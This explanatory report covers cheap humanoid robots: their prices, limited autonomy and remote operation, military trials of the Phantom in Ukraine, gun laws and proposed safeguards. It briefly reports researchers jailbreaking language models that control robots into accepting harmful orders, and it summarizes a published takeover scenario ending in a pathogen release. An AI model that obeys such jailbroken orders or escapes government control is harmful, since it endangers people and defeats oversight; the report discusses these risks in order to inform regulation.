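Unitree, the robot-dog maker, also sells one of the cheapest humanoids, the R1, which it lists at $4,900 or $5,900 before tax and shipping. The R1 is 1.23 metres tall, weighs under 30 kilograms, runs for about an hour and can hold about 2 kilograms with one arm. In China, its starting price fell in June from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 (about $4,300), with immediate delivery, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). A version with two arms on a fixed or mobile base starts at $3,930, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026).

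Neither of the two R1 models with published prices has hands that can grasp. Unitree offers grasping hands only as an option on the EDU version, the only one it lets owners program. Hands can make a humanoid far more expensive. MIT recorded a quote of $60,000 for the EDU version of Unitree's G1, a 1.32-metre robot with a two-hour battery and dexterous hands.

The best-known humanoid for homes is NEO, from the American-Norwegian company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X planned to begin deliveries in the United States in 2026 and elsewhere in 2027. 1X's *NEO* lists a weight of 30 kilograms and a battery life of four hours, and the company says the robot can lift 70 kilograms and carry 25. Its hands can sense touch and control their grip, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) argues that NEO needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

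More than 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). Such counts are rough, and many rely on numbers from the manufacturers. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 22,000 from Counterpoint, 19,100 from a rival firm, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

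### Demonstrations and unsupervised work

Most of these robots don't do ordinary jobs. Over 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, compared with 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics (Yang, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, 2026). Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that at most a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working (Nexithon Technologies, *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger*, 2026). Agility Robotics, which signed the 2022 pledge, took in $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026.

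1X says NEO works autonomously by default and owners can schedule a 1X employee to guide it through chores it doesn't know. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal test, remote operators did most of the chores, according to Particle News' *1x opens preorders for neo*. In October 2026 Computerra, a Russian technology magazine, still described NEO as a robot run by an operator in a headset. 1X's description may be accurate for simple tasks such as opening a door, but nobody seems to have published an independent measure of how much NEO does alone.

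Promotional videos are even weaker evidence. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from humanoid makers and found three labeled as autonomous, all from the American company Figure. Five had no such label, including Unitree's October video of the H2-X, the bodyguard robot, fighting off an intruder. Unitree advertises eight hours of battery life for the H2-X, but Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) notes that this figure is for standing. The day after its unveiling, the robot lost part of a leg in a failed side flip in front of an audience (Global Times, *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026).

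### What Phantom did in Ukraine

The best-documented military trial involves Phantom, a humanoid from the San Francisco startup Foundation Future Industries. The company sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in 2026 for non-combat logistics and reconnaissance, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). The robots' batteries ran down quickly, they had too little protection from water and dust, and they couldn't carry heavy loads. The tests also showed that field robots need stronger joints and must be able to get up unaided after a fall.

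Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026) describes the Phantoms on trial as armed, but Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that they have mainly moved supplies and could use weapons from 2027. The boundary between supply work and combat is not very clear, however. The German broadcaster n-tv illustrated its July report on the trials with a picture labeled as an MK-1 loading a mortar. If the robot was loading it for a crew in action, it was taking part in an attack without holding a gun.

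*These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Foundation also has a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop "humanoid robot soldiers". RFID World, a Chinese trade site, describes the same sum more modestly, as research contracts to study whether the robots can do inspections, move supplies and handle weapons. Foundation says a person should make the final decision on using force, but it has not ruled out armed versions if the US military asks for them.

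In November the company presented the Phantom MK2, which it says can carry 91 kilograms and withstand rain and dust. The company plans to start production in early 2027, but that date looks uncertain because in October it paid its staff late.

### Why armed groups choose drones

The price of the cheapest R1 could buy a group at least seven of the DJI camera drones that JNIM flies in Mali, and the price of one NEO could buy 28.

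| | DJI Mavic camera drone | Unitree R1 | 1X NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $500 to $700 for cheaper models | From $4,900 | $20,000 |
| Battery life | Up to 46 minutes in the air (Mavic 3) | About 1 hour | About 4 hours |
| Distance on one charge | Up to 30 km (Mavic 3) | Perhaps 5 km | Perhaps 20 km |
| Hands that can grasp | No | No | Yes |

The distances for the two humanoids are rough estimates that assume a steady walk of 5 kilometres per hour on level ground. In the mountains of Guerrero, either robot would probably fall long before its battery ran out. A walking robot is also within rifle range for much of its journey, whereas a drone can cross a valley in minutes. Drones often fail too, especially near jammers, but losing one costs a group a few hundred dollars.

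Even on the ground, there are cheaper alternatives to humanoids. Ukraine's military is interested in combat humanoids, but Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects costs and technical limits to favor simpler machines on wheels. Most armed groups can also use people instead. The men who patrol Guajes de Ayala know the terrain, can climb it with a rifle, and don't depend on batteries as a humanoid would.

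Humanoids would become more attractive if they could work outdoors for hours without an operator, get up after a fall, and cost a few thousand dollars with hands included. Even then, a group would need a task that drones do badly, and most of those are indoors or involve handling things. The pepper-gel drones in Florida's schools can't open a closed door, but opening doors was one of the first things 1X promised NEO would do. A cartel might use such a robot to guard a warehouse or carry supplies years before it trusted one in a gunfight.

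### A weapon that nobody attaches

Arming a drone or robot dog means fitting a weapon to it, which takes some skill and leaves a modified machine that police can find. A humanoid with good hands can use guns made for people. RFID World reports that the Phantom MK-1 can operate pistols, shotguns and M-16 rifles, though no public test seems to show how well.

H.5444, the Massachusetts bill, would ban robots "equipped or mounted with a weapon". The phrase clearly covers a robot dog with a rifle bolted to its back, and probably a humanoid with a pistol strapped to its hand. It is less clear whether it covers a humanoid whose owner tells it to take his licensed pistol from a drawer and stand by the front door. A prosecutor could argue that the owner equipped the robot by giving the order. His lawyer could reply that the robot was only carrying the gun, as it would any other household object, and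 courts often read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. Once the robot puts the pistol back, it is no longer armed, and neither it nor the gun has been modified.

If "equipped" were instead read broadly enough to cover any robot that could reach a gun, everyone who owned both a robot and a gun would be a criminal. A kitchen knife would be harder to cover on any reading, because the bill counts as weapons only things designed to hurt, incapacitate or threaten people. A robot that fights as the H2-X does in Unitree's video needs no weapon.

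Legislators could instead regulate behavior. They could make it a crime to have a robot aim or fire a gun at someone, or to threaten a person with any object, whether a human or a robot is holding it. The Massachusetts bill takes this approach in its separate ban on threatening or restraining people with a robot. Such a rule would burden only owners who misuse their machines. But police could seldom act before a threat was made, and the main advantage of banning possession is that it lets them act earlier.

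A second option is to regulate software. Foundation says its new control system may need only 60 demonstrations to learn a physical task. If that is true of handling a rifle, one owner could train a humanoid to do it and send the skill to other owners as a file. A law could ban making or sharing such files for civilian robots, although it would be as hard to enforce as any limit on open-source code. It could also require makers to program their robots not to hold firearms. The robots would then have to distinguish a pistol from a power drill or a toy, and film crews and gun shops would ask for exceptions.

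Rules on ownership would be the easiest to check. A government could register humanoids above a certain strength, or limit how many one person may operate without a license. Such rules would cover a militia that bought 50 humanoids, whatever the robots were holding, but they would also burden the schools, laboratories and entertainers that buy most humanoids today. A rule on behavior is the better place to start, with registration added for strong machines with working hands if they begin to sell in large numbers.

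### Safeguards in force and proposed

As with the Go2, Unitree asks R1 buyers not to make dangerous modifications. It also asks them not to use the robot hazardously. A robot that picks up a gun hasn't been modified, so only the second request would apply, and it is hardly more than advice.

Both companies have the technical means to do more. Unitree advertises continuous remote updates for the R1, so it could add restrictions to robots it has already sold, as long as their owners keep them online. 1X's monthly subscription also gives it a continuing relationship with the customer. No maker is publicly known to have disabled a humanoid because of what its owner did with it.

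1X lets NEO's owners set "no-go" zones in the home, according to The Robot Report, and owners must approve each session before an operator takes over. These limits protect owners from the company's staff but would not stop an owner from using the robot to hurt a neighbor. The operators may be a better safeguard, since an employee steering the robot can see what the owner wants done and refuse. That safeguard will disappear as the robot learns to work alone, and it is already incomplete because 1X also lets owners pilot NEO themselves from anywhere, using a phone and a headset.

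Refusals by the robot's own software are less dependable than an employee's. In 2024 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got language models controlling several robots, including a Unitree Go2, to accept harmful orders they would normally refuse. Ordinary security flaws are another risk. In September 2025 two researchers disclosed one that could let an outsider take control of several Unitree models, including humanoids, and the company said it was releasing fixes. Such flaws could also undermine a remote shutdown, which is useful only if the maker controls it. Righetti and Boulanin cite a finding that most users of the Robot Operating System admit they invest too little in security.

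Righetti and Boulanin list other measures that developers could borrow from elsewhere, such as releasing versions with fewer functions, adding geofences and protecting against tampering. Unitree already omits hands and programming from its cheaper R1s, though probably for commercial reasons. Makers could also screen buyers of the $60,000 models that have hands, as Boston Dynamics does for Spot.

Official standards mostly address accidents. The International Organization for Standardization has had a safety standard for personal care robots since 2014 and has been drafting one for industrial robots that must balance to stay upright. China's industry ministry set up a committee on humanoid standards in late 2025. Such standards can make robots less likely to fall on children or crush fingers, but a robot could meet them all and still follow an order to pick up a gun. Righetti and Boulanin wrote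 in January 2026 that no regulation specifically addressed the misuse of robotics research.

American proposals have focused on where robots come from. In July the Federal Communications Commission banned new foreign models, and the American Security Robotics Act, introduced in March 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or using ground robots from China and other rivals. Neither measure covers what private owners do with their robots, and an American humanoid can hold a gun as well as a Chinese one. Beijing has far more influence over supply because the five largest makers, all Chinese, shipped 85 percent of the world's humanoids in the third quarter. A Chinese requirement to check buyers would therefore affect most of the market.

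### Forecasts for 2027 and after

In August 2026 Counterpoint forecast that companies would ship more than 50,000 humanoids during the year, according to TMTPost. Reaching that total would take another 12,000 shipments in the last three months, fewer than in the previous quarter, so the forecast will probably be right. But shipments are little guide to how many robots will do useful work.

Manufacturers' own forecasts deserve more doubt. Elon Musk said in October that Tesla's Optimus humanoid could be ready for customers in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). In 2024 he had hoped to be producing it in large numbers for other companies by 2026. Foundation said in the first half of 2026 that it aimed to make thousands of robots that year, but its new model won't enter production before 2027. Tuesday Labs, a more cautious New York startup, takes deposits on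 a $20,000 home robot but doesn't expect to deliver any before 2028 (*Media Monitor*, 2026). UBTech, the Chinese maker whose terms ban military use, reported 11,000 orders for a full-sized consumer humanoid before delivering the first one (TechNode, *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1*, 2026).

### When a company's robots can defend it

The villages and militias in earlier cases had dozens or hundreds of fighters. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto, describe a much larger private force in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper describes several ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone, presenting them as possibilities to avoid without claiming that any is inevitable.

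In one scenario, humanoids can do almost any human job by 2027. By 2029 robotics companies own fleets that mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside help. Nobody is sure whether the fleets could also defend their owners, and legislatures can't agree on what to do. Employees grow angry that the authorities won't let them protect themselves, and begin to trust their employer more than their country. Then one company destroys foreign spy drones over its site and strikes back abroad without permission. When its own government tries to bring it under control, the company responds with a cyberattack, and fighting spreads to other companies and countries. The scenario ends when a cornered company releases a pathogen that kills most people.

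The scenario's dates look too early. At the end of 2026 the leading home robot still needs remote help with housework, and running a mine is much harder. But AI is improving quickly, so the rest of the scenario could still happen even if the dates are wrong.

Self-sufficiency is a harder assumption to accept. A robot company depends on chips, motors, electricity and banks that other people control. A worried government could freeze the company's accounts or arrest its executives long before its robots could make their own parts. A company that wanted to fight would also get more from drones than from humanoids, for the same reasons that cartels do. The deadliest step in the scenario is the pathogen, which no rule on armed robots would prevent.

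The early steps are more believable. A company could sincerely say that the state is failing to protect its staff and factories, as the villagers of Guajes de Ayala say about their homes. Like the villagers, it could not claim the right of self-defense that states have under the UN Charter. Yet a government might let the company post armed robots at a remote mine because that costs less than sending police, and might find the arrangement difficult to end once the company had several thousand robots.

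Legislators could prevent this by limiting how many armed machines a company may keep. Because a maker that can update robots remotely may have some control over every one it has sold, the limit would have to count the robots a company can command as well as those it owns.
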